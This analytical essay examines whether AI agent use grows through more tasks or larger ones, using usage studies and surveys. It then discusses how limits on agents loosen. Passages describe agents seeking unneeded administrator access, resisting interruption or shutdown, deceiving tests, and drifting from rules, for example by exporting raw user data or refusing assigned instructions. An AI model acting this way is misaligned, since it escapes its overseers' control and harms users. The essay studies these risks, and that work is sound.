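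This method credits the agent with human work for every action, useful or not. An agent that runs a command, gets an error and runs it again is credited with ten minutes rather than five. As a check, Yang and colleagues had a language model estimate from the wording of the request alone how long a person would take, and the average was 227 minutes. The two averages are close, but neither comes from timing people at work.

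The ten minutes that Yang and colleagues assume for oversight matter more for task size. If a proper review takes a tenth of the time needed to do the work, a 269-minute job needs about 27 minutes of review, nearly three times what they assumed. The total then rises from 36 minutes to about 53, which is still a large saving. In the chaining model, the best task size depends on how review time grows with the task, but Yang and colleagues assume the same ten minutes for every job.

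The matched jobs are probably larger than typical ones. Yang and colleagues kept only sessions in which the agent took at least one action with a tool, such as running code or creating a file, rather than just answering. People may also have sent the same message to both products because the search assistant's answer wasn't enough. Either would make the estimated human time longer than for an ordinary request.

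The length of people's messages is weak evidence that agents need more careful instructions. In the median session, users typed 652 characters to the agent and 448 to the search assistant. Yang and colleagues take the difference as support for their model's assumption that delegating a job takes more effort at the start. But the opening messages were nearly identical by design, so the extra text must have come from the follow-ups.

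### What the same people ask each product to do

Matched requests can't show whether people bring larger jobs to the agent, so Yang and colleagues also looked at requests that users chose freely. They selected 5,000 people who used both products and took one opening message per person from each product. A language model then listed the work each request involved, using the US Department of Labor's occupations database. The database's most specific entries are 18,796 statements of duties, such as "Direct or coordinate an organization's financial or budget activities".

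| Average per request | Search assistant | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational task statements | 2.38 | 3.81 | +60% |
| Detailed work activities | 2.29 | 3.64 | +59% |
| Intermediate work activities | 2.87 | 4.01 | +40% |
| General work activities | 2.24 | 2.95 | +32% |
| Fields of knowledge required | 1.74 | 2.40 | +38% |

About half of the requests to the agent (51%) needed real knowledge of three or more fields, compared with 17% of searches. A financial dashboard, for instance, draws on design, mathematics and accounting. Half of the agent requests were for something new, such as a report, a program or a design, compared with 26% of searches.

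These figures are better evidence on task size than the 26 minutes, because they describe what people asked for. But they measure how many duties a request involves, not how many hours of work it takes. Translating a thousand-page contract might involve a single duty, while a one-page sales summary with a chart might involve three. A request with 60% more duties could therefore take a person less than 60% longer, or many times as long.

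Part of the difference also comes from how Yang and colleagues drew the sample. They again required the agent to have used an execution tool but set no such condition for searches. Suppose a quarter of all opening messages to the agent did not lead it to use an execution tool, and that these messages were as narrow as the average search. The agent's average would then fall from 3.81 duties to 3.45, and its lead over search from 60% to 45%.

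Yang and colleagues also report that 23% of the agent requests involved at least one duty that never appeared in the same users' searches. The comparison is with a pool of 5,000 sampled searches, one per person, rather than with each person's full history, so the figure does not measure how much work people had never given to the search assistant. With nearly 19,000 duties on the list, many will turn up in one sample and not in another by chance. A duty that appears once on average in a sample of 5,000 searches will be absent from about 37% of such samples.

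Some gaps are too large to be chance. The duty of creating graphs and other visualizations of data analysis appeared in 4.6% of agent requests and 0.5% of searches. The duties found only among agent requests were mostly in software development, manuals and other documentation, and graphics. Under 1% of agent requests fell into a broader category of activity that was absent from the searches. People seem to have brought the same subjects to both products but wanted finished work from the agent.

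Work outside people's own occupations also made up a larger share of their agent requests (59%) than of their searches (50%). Yang and colleagues inferred each person's occupation from the subject they searched for most often. This makes searches look closer to people's own fields than they are, because even someone whose searches were spread randomly across subjects would have a most frequent one. The true difference may therefore be smaller than nine percentage points.

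### More searches alongside the agent

People's searches with the search assistant rose when they took up the agent, though they should have fallen if people had simply moved their larger jobs to the agent. Yang and colleagues compared 61,913 people who took up the agent with about as many who did not, matched by subscription, main search topic and earlier search activity. Taking up the agent was associated with 1.05 more searches per day.

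Yang and colleagues attribute the increase in searches to the agent, but someone who starts a demanding project may both adopt the agent and search more because of the project. They found that each additional agent request on a given day was associated with only 0.019 more searches, or about one for every 53 requests. If agent work created the need for searches, searches would probably rise more on days with more agent requests.

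Whatever the cause, people who made broader requests to the agent also sent more small requests to the search assistant. How much of the growth counts as larger tasks depends on how task size is measured. Suppose someone who makes ten searches a day starts using the agent, and then makes 11.05 searches and one agent request a day. Their total number of requests rises by about 20%.

| Size of an agent request compared with a search | Growth in total work | Share from more requests | Share from larger requests |
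|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (duties per request) | 27% | 79% | 21% |
| 10 times (invented) | 111% | 25% | 75% |

Based on the estimated human times, the lower row is probably more accurate for requests where the agent does substantial work. But this person's use of the agent is also invented, and someone who sent it one request a week would add far less to the average.

Over the three months to late May, the agent also received 84 times as many requests in total as in the first week. If weekly use had stayed constant, the total would have been about 13 times the first week's, so average weekly use was about six and a half times its first-week level. The data on duties and fields of knowledge cover the period as a whole, so they can't show whether requests also got broader from week to week.

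Interviews with 25 users revealed growth that the per-request averages don't cover. Several had set up scheduled jobs, such as a weekend summary of the week's email and calendar, or automatic updates to a customer database. Some used these to keep up with work they had neglected, such as overdue invoices. Others sent off batches of tasks and did something else while the agent worked. Both practices add tasks without necessarily making any of them larger.

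The study has limits that affect all of these results. Perplexity sells both products and has an interest in showing that the agent does more, and one of the paper's two corresponding authors works there. The data cover the agent's first three months, when heavy users and paying subscribers were overrepresented. Language models did most of the classification. The researchers couldn't see what people did outside Perplexity, so a request that looks like new work may have moved from another company's product.

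### Agents with a fixed procedure

Anyone using Perplexity's agent can decide afresh how much to hand over each time. Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers usually decide this in advance, and they choose short runs. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and concentrated on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. (Elsewhere in the paper, the 68% refers to fewer than ten steps.)

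With only 60 answers, the true share for similar systems could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, a course and industry events, so the sample isn't representative of all agents. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The interviews show why the runs are short. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set the sequence of work in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the goal or add a stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked the results. Teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, agents planned unpredictably,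 and some users needed quick answers.

Many teams also restricted what the agent could do. One agent that helped engineers with system failures could read data and write a report but not change the live system. Other agents had the same access rights as the employee using them, or worked through an interface that hid most of the underlying system.

An agent that takes few steps may still do a lot of work, because a step in this survey can be much larger than the one-minute step used in the examples above. A single stage of the insurance procedure, for example, might replace a long review by a nurse. Interviewees said that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague. That implies more than 50 minutes for the colleague, although some of that may have been spent waiting for the colleague to become free. A ten-step agent can therefore handle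 tasks of about an hour, with a person checking each task.

When an agent follows a fixed procedure, growth in demand mostly means more runs. If twice as many nurses start using the insurance agent, it handles twice as many approvals, and each still has three stages. The task grows only when the developers add a stage or remove a check. On Codex, by contrast, a user can ask for a day's work by typing a longer or looser request.

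Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and the models their interviewees used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are no longer at the frontier. Research prototypes in the same survey took many more steps than the agents in use. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams experiment with autonomy and then reduce it before release. The prototypes may instead have been early versions of what companies would release a year later. A single survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but interviewees described reliability problems that got worse as tasks became more complex, which gives companies a reason to limit autonomy.

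### Customer service paid for by the answer

Some sellers of customer-service agents charge for each query the agent resolves. The buyer and seller then agree on what counts as one unit of work, which avoids the problem of using turns or sessions as the unit. But the number of resolved queries doesn't show how much work each one took.

Suppose a shop's agent resolves 10,000 parcel-tracking queries a month. Each takes two steps, looking up the order and writing a reply. A year later, the agent resolves 30,000 queries a month. If they are all about parcel tracking, the number of tasks has tripled and their size hasn't changed. If instead the shop has also let the agent handle refunds, and 10,000 of the queries are refund requests that take six steps each, the total has grown from 20,000 steps a month to 100,000. On the logarithmic count, the number of tasks accounts for 68% of that growth and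 task size for 32%.

If the price per resolved query stays the same, the shop's bill triples in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires the number of queries of each type and the permissions the agent had for each. The second shop has also allowed its agent to pay out money, which expands what the agent may do much more than the increase from two steps to six suggests.

Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that such duties widened slowly in 2025. Agents that served outside customers, about 40% of those in use, were particularly restricted. They worked from preselected documents, followed fixed sequences of actions, and needed human approval at critical steps. Under these rules, a company can serve many more customers without changing the size of any task.

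### Firms that use agents more widely

Surveys of managers show that more large companies are adopting agents, but not how much work they give an agent at a time. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people between May and June. Among respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

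Growth in the number of companies using agents belongs to the "users" factor of the equation. The survey counts a bank that rolls out a three-step agent to every branch the same as a bank whose agents work unsupervised for a day. Some of the increase comes from programming, since 31% of respondents at the larger organizations said they were scaling coding agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which summarizes the survey, reports that across companies of all sizes, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing.

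One result in the McKinsey survey does point to new work. Of the respondents, 32% said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the functionality itself with coding agents. These organizations took on projects that a supplier would previously have done. Whether the agents' tasks become larger as a result depends on how the organization's developers divide up each project.

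Businesses also seem to be running the same kinds of task more often, according to data from Anthropic. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, matched samples of Claude use to the occupations database. Between August and November 2025, the ten most common tasks rose from 28% to 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect their software directly to Claude. Office and administrative work rose by about three percentage points to 13%, which Appel and colleagues attribute to routine jobs such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling. But these percentages are shares of traffic, so they don't measure the total amount of work or the size of each task.

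Appel and colleagues call a conversation "directive" if the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little further discussion. In Claude's ordinary chat service, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Most of the fall came from people working on something with Claude over several rounds instead. Anthropic had meanwhile added features such as file creation and memory, which may have encouraged this. Since each round counts as a separate task, the shift suggests more and smaller tasks.

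### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

None of the surveys above asked people how much of their AI work was new. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey that put this question to 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Most of them write code, so their answers are weak evidence about other offices, but they give an estimate of the new demand that the economic models leave out.

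If 27% of the work was new, the total was 37% larger than the part that would have happened anyway. The 27% is a rough estimate because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered five ranges as answers, from "0-20%" to "80-100%". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, a person who had done no new work would have counted as 10%, and the true average of people's estimates could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

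Much of the new work consisted of small additions, such as interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and tools to speed up other work. In a separate analysis of Claude Code logs, 8.6% of tasks fixed minor annoyances that staff said they would normally have put off. Work like this mostly increases the number of tasks. Some of the new work was more ambitious, including projects to scale up existing systems and research that would have taken too much work by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. That multiplies the number of tasks and the amount of compute, but doesn't make the problem larger.

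The same logs show longer tasks. Anthropic compared 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025. The longest run of actions without human input in each transcript averaged 9.8 actions in February and 21.2 in August, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. If each transcript contained the same amount of work, the work per turn rose by about 50%. Claude's ratings of the work's difficulty also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so the increase may have been larger. But the longest run in a transcript isn't a typical one, and a newer model may take more actions to do the same job.

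These results can't be combined into a single split between more tasks and larger ones. Anthropic's monthly samples show changes in the mix of work but not in its total amount. The 27% comes from respondents' own estimates, and the survey wasn't anonymous, so staff may have exaggerated how useful their employer's product was. About half of the respondents volunteered through a general invitation on the company's messaging system, and they may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

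The interviews support the idea that each task carries a fixed overhead. One employee said that a job expected to take under ten minutes by hand was probably not worth giving to Claude. Others said that explaining what they already knew about their team's code took longer than doing the job themselves. Employees preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of the project, or low-stakes. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Many checked Claude's output closely on complex or important jobs, even as its runs between human messages got longer.

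## How each kind of growth could loosen the bounds on a task

Human checks are a fifth bound on a task, alongside limits on its time, resources, permitted actions and end point, because a person who looks at the work can stop the task if those limits turn out to be wrong. Larger tasks strain all five bounds. Having more tasks strains them less, as long as a person specifies each one separately, which doesn't happen with standing tasks.

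### What happens to each limit

Time limits are the simplest case. A lawyer who allows an AI five minutes for each of forty contract summaries can ask for eighty summaries and keep the same limit on each. If the lawyer instead wants a single comparison of all forty contracts, that task needs a longer limit, and it is harder to know how long. Too short a limit leaves the work half done, so the easy choice is to allow too much time.

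Budgets have the same problem. Brynjolfsson, Pei and others found that the cost of one coding task varied up to 30-fold between runs. A buyer who never wants to cut a job short might therefore set the ceiling at 30 times the cost of the cheapest run. The ceiling would be $3 for a ten-cent job and $600 for a $20 job, which leaves room for a lot of activity the job doesn't need.

Larger tasks also tend to need more kinds of access. An agent that arranges a whole trip might need to search for flights, read a calendar, make payments and email colleagues. It would hold all four kinds of access at once, whereas four separate tasks would need only one each. Some combinations are riskier than their parts, since an agent that can both read incoming mail and make payments could pay a fake invoice. More tasks of the same kind need no new access, though people who tire of granting access for each task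 may leave it switched on.

It is much easier to write a finishing condition for "translate this page" than for "make the website better". Large requests can have precise finishing conditions, but these take more work to write.

Human checks become less frequent as tasks grow. In the earlier example of a firm with 200 hours of work a month, a person checks the work every 480 steps when tasks take eight hours, instead of every 30 when they take half an hour. More tasks can also weaken checks if reviewers run out of time. If the firm has 20 hours a month for review and its half-hour tasks increase from 400 to 1,600, the review time for each task falls from three minutes to 45 seconds.

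Some small tasks leave no time for a check. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which must make split-second decisions without consulting a human controller. Each decision is a tiny task when measured in human time.

| Limit | More tasks of the same size | Larger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Same limit on each, more running time in total | Longer limit, harder to estimate |
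| Resources | Same budget for each, more spending unless there is an overall cap | Bigger budget with more slack |
| Permitted actions | Same, unless people leave access switched on | More kinds of access at once |
| Finishing condition | Same, unless a standing instruction starts the tasks | Harder to state as a test |
| Human checks | Same number per hour of work, less time for each if reviewers are busy | Fewer per hour of work |

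### Subgoals and longer plans

An agent asked to find the three cheapest flights to Lisbon has little to decide except where to search. If a user instead types "build me an app to track my stock", the agent has to decide who may log in, where to store the data and whether to delete the old spreadsheet, so it works towards smaller goals that no person wrote down.

A longer plan also changes which smaller goals are worthwhile. An agent can spend effort on something that makes its later work easier, such as wider access to a company's files. This pays off when:

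**saving per step × number of steps that benefit > cost of getting the access**

Suppose getting administrator access takes 20 steps and then cuts the effort of every later step by a tenth. An agent would recover those 20 steps of effort after 200 more steps of work. On a 30-step task, getting access would raise the total effort from 30 steps to 47, so an efficient agent would not seek it. On a 480-step task, it would lower the total from 480 to 452.

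Interruptions follow similar arithmetic. If a person has a 1% chance of stopping the agent at each step, the chance that the person stops it at some point is 26% for a 30-step task and 99% for a 480-step task. An agent that aims only at completion therefore has more to gain from preventing interruptions on the longer task. This doesn't apply to an agent whose aim includes stopping when someone asks.

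The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general version of this idea *instrumental convergence*: many different final goals make the same subgoals useful, including staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky noting in conversation that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could have the subgoal of converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

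### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) raises a similar worry about systems that can do long tasks. Obstacles keep disrupting long plans, and a system that changed targets at each one would seldom finish, so a system that succeeds must keep finding new routes to the same target. Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about the system's inner states. He writes that nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

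He then argues that the AI's target may not be the one developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like good meals and admiring friends, and humans later invented birth control. An AI trained on long tasks might likewise pursue something that only correlated with its training. If it were also very good at getting around obstacles, it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

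Soares calls the post vague and says he gives even less argument for the claim about unintended targets than for the claim about wanting. His argument is also about what a model can do, while task size is about what someone asks it to do. A model that can work for a day keeps that ability when it gets a two-minute job. Growth in task size matters here mainly because it affects training. Buyers who pay for day-long tasks give developers a reason to build more persistent models, which then do the short tasks too. That reason would be weaker if demand grew only through more two-minute jobs.

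One commenter on Soares's post objected that if an AI pursues whatever its prompt asks for, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk assume they can't. Another pointed out that a chess program plans well but does nothing to stop an opponent who flips the board. This commenter argued that if Soares's definition of wanting includes the chess program, then wanting is harmless, and if it excludes the program, then long plans don't require wanting.

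The point about prompts holds up well for agents that people supervise closely. It is weaker for an eight-hour run, because a new prompt helps only if someone is there to write it and the agent acts on it. The chess program is a poor comparison because it can only make moves on the board, which is a firm bound that an agent with access to email and files lacks.

A later reviewer of the post listed three ways in which long-horizon ability might be safe. An AI could want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the task. Developers could shape what the AI wants so that betraying people doesn't seem attractive in new situations. Or people could avoid building AIs that pursue long goals on their own, for example by keeping humans in the loop. Only the third way depends on how much work people hand over at a time.

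In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue more categorically that "long-term planning agents" in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal it once the agents are capable enough. An agent with a reason to escape control also has a reason to behave well during a test. They propose banning the development of sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

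Their argument depends on how far ahead an agent plans, which differs from task size. Translating an archive may take a skilled person a year, but translating each sentence doesn't require planning a year ahead. A trading agent can make thousands of one-second trades in pursuit of profit over ten years. Larger tasks probably involve planning further ahead on average, but applying the argument requires knowing the agent's goal and the period over which it pursues it, as well as how many hours of work it does.

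### Large projects as bounded services

Drexler accepts that gathering resources is useful for some goals, but says that these goals have indefinite scope and duration. In a task with limits on both, he says, pursuing long-term subgoals wastes effort, and developers can train systems not to waste it. This agrees with the arithmetic above for the 30-step task. In the 480-step task, administrator access saves effort before the task ends, so his argument agrees with the arithmetic only if the limits also rule out that access. Drexler still defended the broader view in late 2025, in a newsletter titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*.

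Drexler's main argument about large projects is that people needn't give a whole project to one system. In an example he takes from an earlier paper by Soares, someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and it steals resources, builds laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people for tests. Drexler replies that cancer research already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and reviewing competing proposals. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one system. Patients, physicians and regulators also have a say in parts of it, often by law.

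Drexler's more detailed example is engineering design. One service turns a client's wishes into an informal description, another turns that into a technical specification, and others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. Each stage produces something that a person or another system can inspect. He thinks human oversight adds value here because finding out what the client wants is part of the job.

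He expects people to keep control of the largest decisions for a similar reason. Speed matters in missile guidance and financial trading, so he expects AI to control those actions directly. Strategy usually allows more time, so an AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

People can also set limits on a single long run. Someone who asks an agent to move a shop's records to a new database might set a $50 budget and a Friday deadline, allow changes in only one folder, require the agent to stop for approval before deleting the old records, and count the job as done when 200 named tests pass. The stop for approval splits the work into two tasks if the person reviews the results so far, but a milestone that the agent ticks off by itself does not. The limits also have to work together, because an agent that may edit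 the tests can make them pass without finishing the job.

### Ngo's objections to Drexler

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with Drexler that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. His overall objection is that more powerful services are harder to make individually safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

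He doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and he can't see how separate services would share that work. He adds that systems whose parts have roles humans can specify, or even understand, tend to perform worse than systems that learn their own internal organization.

Coding agents give mixed evidence on this. They often pass parts of long tasks to subagents, so at least some large jobs do divide. But the model decides where to divide them, whereas each stage of Drexler's engineering example produces results that people can inspect. If nobody reads what passes between the subagents, the person still sees one large task, whose only firm limits are those in the opening instruction and the software around it. Ngo's essay might be impossible to divide and still be bounded,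 since the job ends when the text is complete, so work that can't be split can make tasks larger without removing their limits.

Ngo also predicted that if many services needed the same abilities, building one system with all of them would be more efficient. This has largely happened. Looking back after four years, Drexler acknowledged that a single language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that general agentic systems might be more accessible than he had thought, and that their development "seems likely" even though he sees less value in them. He also noted that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role. But the limits on that role then have a different source. A program that can only translate can't make a payment, whereas a general model used for translation may be unable to pay only because someone has withheld access to the bank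 account.

The objection most relevant to task size concerns the coordinator, which has to choose the services, combine their results and respond when plans fail. Ngo argues that it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to run for arbitrarily long periods, even if every service under it were bounded. Suppose a project of 1,000 steps becomes 100 services of ten steps each. A human coordinator would check the work 100 times, but with an AI coordinator there may be only one human check, and the delegated task is still the whole project. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, and that their real disagreement is whether such a system could compete. A firm could also limit the coordinator, for example by requiring it to request a new budget every day, though this would cause some delay.

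Ngo expects competition to push people out of these arrangements. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, there is no reason to keep the chief executive, and the combined system may receive an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler thinks it less likely than Ngo does, because he expects senior people to keep their authority.

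Anthropic found that humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on complex jobs, against 87% on the simplest. These figures cover single actions by agents, not decisions about strategy, so they provide little evidence about chief executives. Huang and colleagues' model of checking suggests that pressure to remove the human may be stronger lower down in a firm, where a worker who skips a check bears little of the loss. Drexler's argument that leaders will keep control doesn't cover such workers.

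Drexler also expected little demand for unified agents with open-ended goals, because services could do the same work. That is plausible for someone who wants a bridge or a medical diagnosis, but less so for someone who just wants more money and has little reason to define when the job is finished.

### How many small tasks can add up to an unbounded one

A standing task, such as watching an inbox, has no finishing condition, even if each piece of work it starts does. Each run ends when the agent sends a reply, but the next email starts another run without anyone's approval.

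One of the commenters on Soares's post described the same structure in software. A language model that only answers the question it is given may show no worrying long-term goal, but a program that runs the model in a loop, repeatedly asking for the next action, carrying it out and reporting the result, could still behave as though it had one. Another participant found this reassuring because corporations also achieve long-term goals without every part sharing them, but it is reassuring only if someone still controls the loop.

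Shared memory can connect tasks that would otherwise be separate. Drexler suggests using copies of a system that carry no memory from one problem to the next, so that each decision is separate. He lists shared histories and repeated decisions that everyone can observe among the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier. In a later review, he calls persistent memory and communication between models "strictly optional". They are technically optional, but users like agents that remember their preferences, and many products now offer this.

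Memory also affects when gathering resources is worthwhile. In the earlier example, administrator access became worthwhile after 200 steps, so no single 30-step task would justify it. But if the access carries over between tasks, 16 such tasks total 480 steps, and it becomes worthwhile during the seventh.

There is a similar effect when one task's output feeds the next and no person reads it in between. An agent might summarize customer complaints every night, a second might turn the summary into a list of product changes, and a third might edit the website. Each task is small and ends with a finished document, but if a person reads only the website, the three tasks form one chain, and a misreading in the first summary reaches customers. Drexler himself warns that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and says that how to avoid this needs more study. In his most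 alarming example, a system with internet access has the single objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts, and could profit by betting on a fall in share prices and then crashing a power grid.

Running more tasks, even if none of them gets larger, also has effects that limits on each task don't cover. Drexler notes that better AI tends to raise demand, which leads to more running copies, more resource use and more unexpected consequences. He compares this to evolution, since the systems that people copy and keep are those that stay useful and secure resources, even if none of them plans to. Total AI activity can therefore grow without a set limit while every task is bounded.

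### An invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler has 60 overdue invoices of $2,000 each and tells an agent to "keep overdue invoices under $50,000". Every workday morning, the software starts one run for each overdue invoice. A run reads the customer's record, sends one email, may take up to 2% off the balance, and then stops.

| Limit | Each run | The instruction behind the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | No end date |
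| Resources | 20 cents | No total |
| Permitted actions | One email, up to 2% off | No limit per customer |
| Finishing condition | Email sent | None, since new invoices keep falling due |
| Human checks | None | None, unless someone opens the records |

If all 60 invoices stay unpaid for a month of 22 working days, the log contains 1,320 tasks. Together they cost at most $264 and run for at most 110 hours. In the log, they appear as many small tasks, each with strict limits.

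But a customer who doesn't pay gets 22 emails. If each run takes another 2% off the remaining balance, the debt falls by 36%, from $2,000 to about $1,280. No run has broken its limits, but nobody approved a discount of that size. If the runs also share a notes file, and one run records that customers reply faster when an email mentions legal action, later runs may start threatening to sue, although the original instruction didn't include this.

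The wholesaler could instead ask for a single eight-hour task in which the AI goes through all the overdue invoices, drafts the emails, proposes discounts and stops for approval. That task is about a hundred times as long as a five-minute run, but it is better bounded. The wholesaler could also keep the daily runs and add limits to the instruction, such as an end date, a maximum of three emails and one discount per customer, and a weekly review of the notes file. With those limits, the number of invoices could grow tenfold without loosening the bounds, as long as the reviewer had time to keep up.

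Rules that depend on task length would have to account for such cases. Osogami argues in the title of a position paper, *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), for a measure close to the number of steps between human checks. This measure would classify the invoice agent correctly if a sequence lasted until a person next looked at the work. If each run counted as a separate sequence, the agent would appear to take only a few actions at a time.

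### Premises that researchers could test

Several steps in these arguments can be tested empirically. Companies that sell agents could measure whether people spend less time checking each hour of work as tasks get longer. They could also record, for requests of different estimated sizes, how many include a budget, a deadline, forbidden actions and a test for completion. If large requests include these limits as often as small ones do, the claim that larger tasks have looser bounds would be much weaker.

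Testing whether longer tasks give agents more reason to gather access requires a controlled experiment. Researchers could give the same agent short and long tasks, make unneeded administrator access available in both, and record how often it takes the access. They would have to report the rate per step as well as per task. If the agent takes an unauthorized action at one step in a thousand regardless of task length, about 3% of 30-step tasks and 38% of 480-step tasks will contain at least one. More incidents per task are therefore not evidence that longer planning changes the agent's behaviour, though they still matter to the people who have to deal with them.

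Part of Soares's argument can also be tested. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Three other simple tests correlated at above 0.8. This supports the idea that models that adapt better to obstacles also do better on harder work, but the results are preliminary, and newer models may simply do better on everything. The correlations also don't show that adaptable models resist correction. Researchers could test this by changing an agent's instructions halfway through a task and seeing whether models that overcome more obstacles are also slower to drop the old goal.

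The dispute between Drexler and Ngo is partly about cost. To compare price, speed and quality, a firm could run the same projects as one long task, as services with a person reading the results in between, and as services under an AI coordinator. The results would probably differ between fields and change as models improve.

Other premises are harder to test. One critic of Soares predicted with 70% confidence that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. He expected AI to manage such long tasks without becoming goal-directed in general. Another commenter replied that the disagreement was about whether the AI would still be "tool-like", and that nobody had said how to measure this.

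If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, a sufficiently capable agent that resisted shutdown in a test would support their concern, but one that complied would show little about what it would do outside the test. Their claim applies to agents above some level of capability, so it matters whether current agents are below it.

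## What tests and incidents show about longer tasks

A fair test of whether agents break their limits more often on longer tasks would change only the length. Real work rarely allows this, because longer jobs also tend to be harder, need more tools and go to more capable models. Since 2025, several research groups have lengthened an agent's run while holding some of these things fixed. In most of their experiments, some agents followed instructions less well as the run went on, while others held steady. The content of the run usually had more effect than its length.

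### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. The agent ran a fictional investment fund whose main goal was to hold companies with low carbon emissions. It first had to pursue profit until it met a set target, then notice that it had met the target and return to the emissions goal. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps, each standing for a quarter of trading, and scored only the ten steps that followed. The scored part therefore had the same length, tools and choice in every run.

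All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it had bought for profit.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but swapped the agent's replies for random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, and that distance from the original instruction matters much less. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

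Those four models are now old, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare newer ones. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran it anyway in *Inherited Goal Drift*, on models from 2025 including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, emails and news reports pressed the agents to give up a profit goal for an environmental one. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted noticeably. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue while messages urged them to favour the sickest. Most of the newer models followed the instruction for all 45 steps. The test measures only whether agents follow instructions, and many people would prefer an agent that disobeyed this one.

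Length still mattered when agents had to change goals. In the version with a temporary goal, most models drifted more after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one.

The newer models also did worse when they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift from its goal for 30 steps, then gave its whole history to another model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. A long task that passes between several agents can therefore drift even if the last agent would have kept to the goal when working alone. The experiment is an extreme case, since a firm would rarely have a strong model continue from a weak model's full record of bad decisions.

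### Rules in long sessions

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in a row and one rule that applied to all of them. They shuffled the requests in every run, so later ones were no harder on average than earlier ones. In one setting, the rule favoured speed over security, and they planted comments in the code in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the rule through all twelve requests.

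Neither was reliable in every setting. Haiku's instructions required it to write passwords into the code, but it increasingly refused when comments warned against doing so. Grok sometimes exported users' records without anonymizing them after comments argued that the raw data was more useful.

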